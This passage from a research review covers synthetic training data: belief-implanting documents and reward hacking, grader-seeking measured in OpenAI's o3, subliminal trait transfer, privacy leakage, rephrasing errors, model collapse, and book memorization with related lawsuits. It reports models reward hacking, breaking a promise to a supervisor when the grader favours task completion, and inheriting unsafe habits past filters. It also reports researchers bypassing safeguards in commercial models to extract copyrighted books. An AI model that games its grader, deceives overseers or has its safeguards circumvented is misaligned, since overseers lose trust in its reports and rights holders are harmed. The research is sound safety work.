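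However, the two sets of documents may differ in more than the age of the association. The sample that Jose and Stastny publish from the ethics set describes what kind of AI cheats. The sample from the main set is mostly about developers who came to value reward hacking, and it praises AIs that find loopholes and report them, in contrast to systems that exploit them silently. In reinforcement learning, the model earned its reward for the exploit whether or not it reported it. A model that learned this distinction from the document might therefore class its own cheating as the harmful kind.

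The model's favorable ratings of its own cheating count against this explanation but do not rule it out. Documents that describe reward-hacking AIs as honest and considerate in everything else would match the ethics set more closely. Jose and Stastny suggest another change, writing about the particular exploits that the model will learn.

They also tested whether the documents had been too concentrated. When ordinary text made up 90% or 99% of the mixture instead of half, misalignment before reinforcement learning rose slightly. This suggests that concentration did not cause the initial misconduct, but it does not show how diluted documents would affect the model once it learned to cheat. At 99%, only about 1,500 synthetic documents remained, so some of the initial misconduct might come from training a finished assistant on ordinary web text. Training a model on that text alone could test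 this.

It is harder to tell whether more documents would have worked. The documents that failed contained more than three times as many tokens as the ones that succeeded, but overriding an association may take much more text than adding one. Jose and Stastny think a larger set of documents might work, as might training that adjusts all of the model's parameters instead of a small number of added ones. In the ship-dispatch experiments, though, even a billion tokens of documents did not outweigh a few conflicting examples.

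A belief learned from documents may also be unable to do what an inoculation prompt does, because the prompt is removed after training and the belief stays. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, found that changing the prompt between training and testing can by itself make a trait less visible. When they rephrased the inoculation prompt to reduce this effect, the wanted trait carried over better, but so did the unwanted one. If inoculation works partly by tying cheating to a cue that is later absent, documents cannot reproduce that part of the effect.

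The prompt's absence during testing probably doesn't fully explain why inoculation works. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models, including ones pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. Some of the protection remained even when the prompt was present during testing. An explanation that persists after training can therefore help somewhat, at least when it was also in the prompt during training.

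Even documents that do not defend reward hacking can fail to help. Jose and Stastny summarize work by Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026), who tried to prevent the emergent misalignment that follows when a developer trains a model to comply with every request. Adding synthetic documents to fine-tuning on conversations based on a constitution did not make it work better. The models trained with documents also showed more conditional misalignment, which appears only when the prompt contains certain cues.

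### Contrasting beliefs about the grader

Implanted beliefs can change a model's behavior substantially when they concern something the model already pursues. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect to study models from OpenAI. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model may behave well, without reward hacking, as long as it believes that good behavior scores highly. Its ordinary behavior then looks the same as that of a model that aims to do what its developers intend.

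To separate the two motives, the researchers trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, their preferences are reversed. The measure is

grader gap = R(grader favors f, leadership opposes f) − R(grader opposes f, leadership favors f)

where R is how often the model shows behavior f after training on those documents. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

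The documents have to describe both parties, because a model might otherwise assume they agree. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership followed an invented European law on coding style, reasoning that the leadership must support the law.

In the main honesty test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. Højmark and colleagues tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents that said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on documents that said the grader rewarded honesty. The difference was much smaller for an early version, which broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time. The late version had broken its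 promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any documents, so the large change came from the documents that said honesty was rewarded.

In tests of coding style, the gaps grew in later versions when the grader was one of the two parties, but changed comparatively little when it was not. If later versions simply absorbed documents better, or reasoned for longer and so recalled them more often, that should have affected the gaps in both cases.

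Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models with known habits. After OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b learned to reward hack, its average grader gap on one choice of coding style rose from 33 to 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15. The method was less accurate for a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

Influencing the model was easier here than in Jose and Stastny's work. These documents described how to earn a reward that the model was already inclined to seek, and the researchers tested the model without further training. Jose and Stastny's documents had to change what a model would later learn from its own cheating.

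Jose and Stastny's model may also have seldom used its implanted favorable view of reward hacking while it was learning to cheat. Højmark and colleagues found in early experiments that models could state an implanted belief when asked but often did not use it in a task. They therefore left out the ordinary web text and the opening tag that Slocum and colleagues had used to make implanted claims less intrusive, whereas Jose and Stastny kept both. An inoculation prompt avoids this problem because it appears before every attempt. Poor recall is unlikely to be the only cause, though, since the documents about ethics were mixed with just as much ordinary text and still influenced what the model learned.

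## What the rewriting model passes on to the student

Any model that writes training text can change the student in ways developers did not intend, in addition to the deliberate changes described in the previous sections. It can pass on its own preferences, reveal private details from its sources, get facts wrong and leave out whatever is unusual.

### Traits that the text never mentions

In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher (the model that generated its training data) from data unrelated to the trait. In a 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those numbers, named the owl as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, as Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Misaligned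 teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way.

The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, summarize a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps explain this. Suppose fine-tuning has changed the teacher's weights from θ to θ + δ, while the student's are still θ. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs then changes the student's weights by approximately

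c × Fδ

Here c is a small positive number, and F (the Fisher matrix) describes how strongly the model's predictions on this text respond to changes in its weights. F can stretch δ and turn it by at most a right angle, because δᵀFδ is never negative. So even a training step on lists of numbers moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst sideways. This isn't guaranteed for a student with different starting weights, because the same change could have a different effect in its network. If the rewriting model is identical to the student's starting point, δ is zero and there is nothing to pass on. A model that writes its own training text, as in Active Reading, could pass on a trait only if its instructions or some extra training had first given it one.

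*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the theorem covers only a small first training step. In practice, the effect usually takes tens of thousands of examples. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied teachers whose trait was a known vector added to their internal state. The first training steps lined up poorly with that vector because F distorted their direction, and further training corrected this only gradually.

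The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favorite animals, up from 8.9%. Without the system prompt used in training, the rate fell to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports no transfer with full training in three models. Pretraining normally updates every parameter, so the risk may be lower there than in fine-tuning, but these experiments used only about 10,000 examples.

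Results for the same model can also conflict. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, trained a Llama 3.1 model that chose the target animal almost every time. They also added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, which strengthened the transfer by a factor of 1.3 in Llama and 1.9 in Gemma. Noise should have weakened the transfer if the numbers had carried meaningful associations, such as nines for a cat's nine lives. The signal seems to depend largely on accidental connections inside one particular network.

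*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) questions whether these students learn a preference, since a student that names owls more often may have learned the concept of an owl without learning to like owls. But Blank and colleagues note that a student of a cat-loving teacher never names the cat as its least favorite animal.

### Paraphrases that carry a trait

Gisler and colleagues tested whether faithful paraphrases can pass on the paraphrasing model's preferences to a student. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it write multiple paraphrases of 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. They kept only paraphrases that another model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for fidelity, and fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of them. Compared with a student trained on a neutral model's paraphrases, the new student chose its teacher's favorite animal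 19.1 percentage points more often for dolphins and 11.1 points more often for eagles. The effect was only 2 to 3 points for wolves and elephants, and was not statistically significant for owls.

The student picked up the teacher's preference even when the text contradicted it. After a dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults such as "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing", the student trained on the paraphrases chose dolphins 18.1 points more often. Paraphrases of the same insults by a neutral teacher had no significant effect, so frequent mention of dolphins does not explain the result.

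Hadley and Gultepe cite Schrodi and colleagues for the claim that paraphrasing destroys the signal. But Gisler and colleagues describe the same work as showing that transfer weakened when the student's prompts were a paraphrase of the teacher's. That result is compatible with Gisler and colleagues' own finding, because they kept the prompts fixed and had the biased model itself do the paraphrasing.

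Having an unbiased model paraphrase suspect text may not clean it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting every sample with another model did not reliably remove a planted sentiment. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Using a rewriting model from another family should therefore reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

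### Private details in synthetic text

A rewriting model can restate private details from a page in its prompt, but private details can also leak when the generator was only trained on the source and writes entirely new text. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) added test sentences, known as canaries, to a collection of film reviews and a collection of news articles. Each canary had a 50% chance of being included, and they inserted 12 copies of each one selected. They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on each collection and had it generate a new one of the same size.

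An attacker who saw only the synthetic text then tried to work out which canaries the original had contained. In the best attack, the attacker fitted a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it to the synthetic text, and checked whether a canary was more probable than in text from comparison models. Meeus and colleagues report scores of 0.71 for the reviews and 0.66 for the news, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An attacker with access to the fine-tuned model scored above 0.9.

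The synthetic text contained almost no long copies of the canaries. In one set of 50-word canaries, an average of 29.6 of each canary's two-word sequences appeared in the synthetic text when the canary had been in the training data, compared with 28.0 when it had not. The model memorized the strangest sentences best but rarely wrote anything like them when asked for a film review. The canaries that leaked the most tended to begin normally and end oddly. The Varga passage similarly opens like an ordinary staff profile and ends with an unexpected dismissal.

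These tests are close to the worst case, because the attacker had the rest of the original data and each canary appeared many times. They also establish only that a sentence was present, which is a much weaker result than recovering an unknown fact.

Differentially private generation limits how much any one record can affect the synthetic text. Developers can train the generator with calibrated noise or add the protection while it writes. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes a version of the second approach that compares predictions made with and without the private records. The generator uses the public prediction where the two agree and draws on its privacy allowance only where they differ. Common words therefore use little of the allowance, and most of it goes to words that depend on the private source, which are often the ones that make the text useful.

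The loss of usefulness can be large. In *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text* (2025), models trained on private synthetic text averaged about half the performance of models trained on real data when ε was 4 or less. Some of that loss came from the generators, since even synthetic text without privacy protection fell short of the real data. On a set of reviews of scientific papers, a classifier trained on private synthetic text from *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) scored 24.85%, compared with 20.12% for the usual private training method and 34.60% for the real reviews. *SynBench* (2025) found that no method was best on every dataset and that one produced degenerate text under strong privacy settings.

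Weaker privacy settings preserve more of the content but guarantee little protection. At ε = 8, including one record can make a given outcome almost 3,000 times as likely. In one test at that setting, *SynthTextEval* (2025) found slightly better privacy than without protection, but the privacy risk stayed relatively high, probably because the source collection was small.

### Facts that rephrasing changes

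Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, measured errors in a corpus of rephrased French medical pages. They told the rewriting model to invent no medical facts and to reject pages with too little medical content, since such pages encourage fabrication. A judge model checked 501 pairs of original and rephrased documents. It flagged invented facts in 9.0% of pairs, changes to clinical relations in 3.6% and changes to negations in 1.6%. In total, 10.4% of pairs had at least one of these errors. At that rate, about 1.4 million of the corpus's 13.6 million documents would contain one.

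One published example shows how natural these additions can look. A baby's story, told in the first person, mentions intensive care and "tubes everywhere". The rephrased clinical note lists intubation and strict bed rest, neither of which is in the story. The paper presents this example as preserving the medical content.

The rewriting method affects the error rate. In a comparison in *RePro*, ReWire, which expands on a page's main points, added the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to a short web page about the Gallipoli campaign of 1915. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026), only 34.8% of the texts that a one-billion-parameter model converted into new formats were faithful to their sources. Training with a reward for faithfulness raised this to 96.1%. The judge that supplied the reward was wrong on 5% of its validation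 examples, so a rewriting model could also earn the reward by making errors that the judge misses.

Some errors come from the rewriting model's prior knowledge. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) had models rewrite patients' accounts before answering medical questions about them. The models added details that a typical case description would include, and 12% of the values they invented matched the textbook case behind the account, apparently from memory. Each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point. Rewriting still raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 points across the 11 models that could do it properly.

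A model may also replace a claim it treats as false. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) has a category for summaries that do this without saying so, such as one reporting that a study confirmed 2 + 2 = 4 when the document says 2 + 2 = 5. This helps when the source is wrong, but it could introduce errors into a true account of something unlikely. A rewriting model that predicts honesty will be rewarded might write that the harbor board thanked Ilse Varga and kept her on. These studies do not compare rare facts with common ones, but such errors should affect rare facts most.

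### Variety lost over generations

A fact that appears in one of every million texts has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of a million. If it is absent, a model trained only on that sample cannot learn it, and neither can any later model trained only on the first model's output. *Model collapse* is the decline that occurs as successive models train on the output of earlier ones. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), it is inevitable if no real data remains.

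*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replies that developers need not discard the real data. Its experiments avoided collapse by adding each generation's synthetic data to everything that came before. A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose each generation estimates an average from n measurements, then generates n new ones around its estimate. If the new measurements replace the old, every round adds the same amount of sampling error, and after ten rounds the variance of the estimate is ten times the original. If each generation pools all the measurements so far, round k adds only 1/k² as much. The variance, as a multiple of the original, is then

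1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²

after g rounds. This is 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to a wide range of statistical models.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) objects that, in the models it analyzes, mixing in real data removes the damage only if the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Part of the disagreement is over the word "collapse". *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) distinguishes error that grows without limit from the lasting but limited harm that mixed data may cause. Keeping the original data prevents the unlimited growth in error, but a developer still has to measure the limited harm.

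Rewriting carries less risk than unrestricted generation because the model works from a real page each time. Yu and Xiong rewrote the same original pages repeatedly and trained students with up to 2 billion parameters on the originals and rewrites together. They found no collapse towards a narrow range of text, and the mixture was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much unique text as repeating the originals. Their method rewards faithfulness and rewrites only original pages, so the result may not hold for looser rewriting or for pipelines that rewrite earlier rewrites.

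### Checks on a rewritten corpus

The most direct check is to have a judge model compare a sample of rewritten texts with their sources, looking for omissions as well as additions. This can estimate how common errors are, but it will miss errors that the judge also rates as plausible. The check would be more informative if the sample included many obscure facts and developers checked some by hand. Developers can also count how many rare names and figures remain across the corpus. That would reveal lost variety, but it would not detect when a rewrite keeps a name and attaches the wrong fact to it.

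A search for names, numbers and copied passages finds obvious privacy leaks but would miss the slight shifts in word pairs that Meeus and colleagues detected. Planting canaries before rewriting can reveal these shifts. The canaries need to begin with ordinary text, because a random string may leave no trace even when real records do. A failed attack would not prove that the corpus is safe, since a better attack might succeed.

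Filtering text for an unwanted trait is much less reliable. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student models inherited an unsafe habit from a teacher's records of safe tasks, even though a keyword filter and an auditing model had checked the records. Checking examples one at a time can miss a pattern that exists only across the whole corpus, and filtering can also create such a pattern.

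Egan and colleagues look for the trait in a student's weights instead. They have the suspect model generate datasets for several unrelated tasks, fine-tune the same starting model on each, and calculate

u ∝ S⁻¹m

where m is the average change in the weights and S measures how much the changes differ between tasks. Skills vary from task to task, so S⁻¹ suppresses them and leaves whatever the suspect model passes on every time. When the researchers amplified this direction in a Qwen model, it began to mention the hidden favorite animal in answers about other subjects.

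The calculation always produces some direction, whether or not a trait exists, so a person has to interpret the result. It can also miss a trait that the student picks up unevenly across tasks. Egan and colleagues consider such traits less dangerous, but misconduct that appears only after a particular cue could still do serious harm. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the rewriting model itself and recording which model wrote each text. Such tests take fewer resources than training several students, but they find only the traits that someone thinks to test for.

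## What released models reproduce

Most of the experiments so far used models that researchers had trained or fine-tuned themselves. Outside researchers don't control the training data of released models such as Llama and Gemini, so they can only test how much of a known text a model reproduces. Many of them use books, which are the subject of several copyright lawsuits.

### The probability of an exact continuation

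The usual test for verbatim memorization gives a yes-or-no result from one 50-token continuation, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token (greedy decoding). Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced this yes-or-no result with a probability. For a prefix x and a continuation y₁ to y₅₀,

p = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y₅₀ | x, y₁, …, y₄₉)

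Running the true text through the model once gives all 50 factors of p, so finding p doesn't require generating thousands of outputs. This requires access to the token probabilities, so it suits open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

A single greedy attempt can miss a passage that the model would often reproduce. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 99% at 49 of 50 steps, but at the remaining step it has 45% and another token has 55%. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token at that step every time, so the test detects no memorization. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities would produce the whole passage about 27.5% of the time (0.99^49 × 0.45).

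*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as extractable if p is at least 0.1%. That threshold is stricter than it looks, because a model must give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87% to reach it. The researchers checked the threshold on a novel published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every continuation had a probability at least a trillion times smaller than the threshold.

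### Books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of almost 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. They picked half of the books at random and chose the rest to include famous works, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta. For each book, they tested a new 100-token passage about every ten characters, then calculated how much of the book lay within extractable continuations. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of those authors:

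| Model | Book | Share with p of at least 1% | Share with p of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Memorization varies widely between books, which an average would hide. Only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, yet the model had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. For most of the 200 books, less than 2% of the text was extractable from either of the two large Llama models in the table.

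The test supplies genuine text from the book before each continuation, so these shares do not mean that a reader could obtain the book from the model. However, Cooper and colleagues also generated nearly all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from only the novel's first few words. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

A low extractable share can also understate what a model has memorized. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, but nearly 80% was extractable with 800-token prefixes.

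### Commercial models and suppressed text

Companies train their commercial models to avoid reciting copyrighted text, and some also filter the output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. Counting only long, nearly exact passages, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini or Grok.

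These figures come from each model's most successful run, and the settings differed between models, so they can't be used to rank the models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% is weak evidence about how much it had memorized. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less.

Fine-tuning can bring back text that a model no longer recites. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on books by 32 other authors. They measured the share of a book's words that appeared in matching runs of at least five words in any of 100 attempts per excerpt. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged about 7% on the full set of 81 test books, and its longest copied run was 26 words. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced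 up to 85–90% of some books, with single runs of more than 460 words.

The average after training on Murakami was 48.5%, but this overstates the copying because more than three quarters of the matched text was in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% was in runs of over 50 words. Results for individual books are stronger evidence of copying. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

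Meta released both the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so Liu and colleagues could test the same books at each stage. The pretrained model scored as high as 92.0%, with a run of 2,680 words. The post-trained version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%. Fine-tuning it on Murakami raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%, so post-training had mostly hidden the memorized text without removing it.

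How much memorized text the models reproduced depended heavily on the fine-tuning text. In a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels led models to reproduce about as much of the book as fine-tuning on Murakami's did, while fine-tuning on model-written stories led them to reproduce very little. Liu and colleagues think Woolf's novels had this effect because the models had almost certainly trained on them before. If so, fine-tuning on synthetic text is less likely to make a model reproduce memorized books. But this comparison used only one test book, and the synthetic stories may differ from Woolf's novels in other relevant ways.

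### Competing explanations

Outsiders cannot tell which treatment of the training data produced these results. For example, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B are similar in size, but about 49% of *The Alchemist* was extractable from the Llama model and only 4–6% from the other two. Meta may have trained on the book more often or kept more web pages that quote it. The other developers may have removed more duplicates or never had the complete book. Choosing between these explanations would require the training data and a record of how each developer processed it.

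Knowing one source of a model's training data is not enough to tell what the model memorized. Pythia 12B was also trained on Books3, but it memorized almost none of *Harry Potter*. It is much smaller than the large Llama models, and the rest of its training was different too.

Liu and colleagues found that models reproduced more of a book the more ratings it had on Goodreads, with a rank correlation of 0.70. This is consistent with repetition causing memorization, since popular books have more copies and quotations online. They also searched two web corpora, totaling more than 8 trillion tokens, for the longest passages the models had reproduced. About 90% of the passages over 150 words were in neither corpus, which they take as evidence that developers had trained on complete pirated books. But when they ignored capitalization and punctuation, only about 13% were missing. Slightly altered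 copies on the web could therefore explain more of the memorization than the exact search suggests.

With a finished commercial model, outsiders can neither retrain without duplicates, as Lee and colleagues did, nor plant passages, as in Hubble.

### How serious a privacy threat

In *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) call verbatim repetition of pretraining data an "overrated" threat. They argue that research has shown memorization of pretraining text to pose no significant risk to privacy, security or copyright, especially when the text appeared fewer than four times. Nearly half of the 1,322 papers on AI and privacy they reviewed concerned leaks of training data, but they worry more about companies that store private chats, agents that pass on confidential documents, and models that infer or collect personal details.

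This is largely compatible with the book results, because the two sides are measuring different things. Cooper and colleagues looked for the works that a model had memorized most, many of them famous and widely copied. Mireshghallah and Li are mainly concerned with harm to individuals, and an ordinary person's details may appear on only a few pages. Hubble's results suggest that a model is unlikely to reproduce a single page about Ilse Varga word for word. The two sides also overlap, since Mireshghallah worked on the fine-tuning study.

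However, the argument is too broad for copyright, since models have reproduced whole books. It is also weaker for passwords and similar secrets, because the harm comes from a model repeating them exactly. Mireshghallah and Li themselves cite a scan that found about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in one web archive, 63% of which appeared on more than one page. They also accept that memorization during fine-tuning is a danger, because developers often train on the same small dataset many times.

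Extraction tests also miss private facts that a model reveals in other words.

### Filters that block exact copies

A developer can block copied text as the model generates it, without changing the model. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that does this in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. Before the model adds a token, a program checks whether that token would complete a ten-token run on a stored list of runs from the training data. If so, the program makes the model generate a different token. The check never misses a run on the list, though it occasionally blocks one that isn't on it. In their experiments, the list contained runs that occurred at least ten times in the Pile.

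Even with the filter, the GPT-Neo models still produced near-copies. A model could misspell a word, change the punctuation or write "&" for "and", then continue the memorized text. The filter made the output less similar to the training data on average, but it sometimes changed only one token after every ten. At that rate, a model could reproduce the Varga passage with about six small changes and still include her name and the fact that she was dismissed.

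GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a filter to block matches of roughly 150 characters, but the filter let near-copies through. In one case, Copilot reproduced a software license with a misspelling and some changed capitals.

Ippolito and colleagues found that counting near-copies along with exact copies raised the number of memorized passages in models without a filter, at most doubling it. They warn that their similarity score is only a rough guide to what a person would recognize as a copy.

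### Training a model to prefer paraphrases

Paraphrases can also help after pretraining, when it is too late to change the original corpus. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, searched a million web documents for passages that a model could continue almost exactly, and selected the 16,000 closest matches. A larger model paraphrased each one. They then trained the first model to prefer the paraphrase y to the original x by minimizing

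loss = −log σ( β log [π(y) / π₀(y)] − β log [π(x) / π₀(x)] )

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a text during this training, and π₀ is the probability it assigned beforehand. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The loss falls as the paraphrase gains probability relative to the original.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The web and book columns show how often the model's continuation overlapped with more than half of the original. The creative writing column shows the percentage of long word sequences in new stories, poems and speeches that also occur in the Pile. The last column shows how often the model could quote a well-known text on request, so a higher number is better.

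| Further training | Web | Books | Creative writing | Requested quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Unlearning the test books | 28.2 | 0.4 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| Paraphrases alone | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| ParaPO on random passages | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| ParaPO on memorized passages | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

ParaPO reduced copying in creative writing by about a quarter, from 17.3 to 12.9. Training only on the paraphrases did not reduce copying, so the comparison with the original seems to be essential. But the model became almost unable to quote texts on request, and its accuracy on MMLU fell from 64.0% to 61.2%.

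Ordinary post-training had a larger effect on creative writing. Tulu 3, an assistant built from the same Llama model, scored 8.7 before ParaPO. Chen and colleagues then trained Tulu 3 with an instruction that either allowed or forbade copying, and mixed in general examples of better and worse answers. The creative writing score fell to 6.3 when the instruction forbade copying. When it allowed copying, the model answered 27.5% of the quotation requests correctly, down from 28.0%.

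The quotations show that the text was still in the model. Fine-tuning like Liu and colleagues' might therefore undo the protection. Chen and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters and note that ParaPO does not address copying of characters, events or style.

### Memorized text in court

In GEMA v OpenAI, the Munich court held that song lyrics memorized in OpenAI's models were copies, even though the models stored them as probabilities. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes the finding that the probabilities of the lyrics' tokens were "often close to 100%". OpenAI had relied on a European exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but the court found that memorization serves no such analysis. According to De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the exception may cover training only where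 it does not lead to memorization. On that reasoning, careful data preparation could affect whether training is lawful.

OpenAI appealed the ruling, and the case was still pending in August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*. On July 31, 2026, the Munich court also ruled largely in GEMA's favor against the music generator Suno, and that judgment was not final either. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which store imperfect copies of pictures and recordings. This contradicts the London ruling in Getty Images v Stability AI, which concerned an image generator.

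*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported in November that American courts had not settled whether companies may train on copyrighted works. In Kadrey v Meta, the court ruled for Meta without deciding whether the model's weights were copies. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) quotes the Kadrey court's finding that an expert could get no more than fifty words and punctuation marks of the plaintiffs' books from Llama. Cooper and colleagues likewise recovered almost nothing from Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, but they found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff. Results for one book are therefore poor evidence about another, which makes it harder for authors to sue as a group.

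Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, and Lemley discloses having represented Meta and Anthropic in such cases. They think American courts applying current law will most likely find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract, though they consider this outcome unsatisfying. Under that test, hiding memorized text through post-training could protect a developer, at least until someone found an easy way to bring it back.
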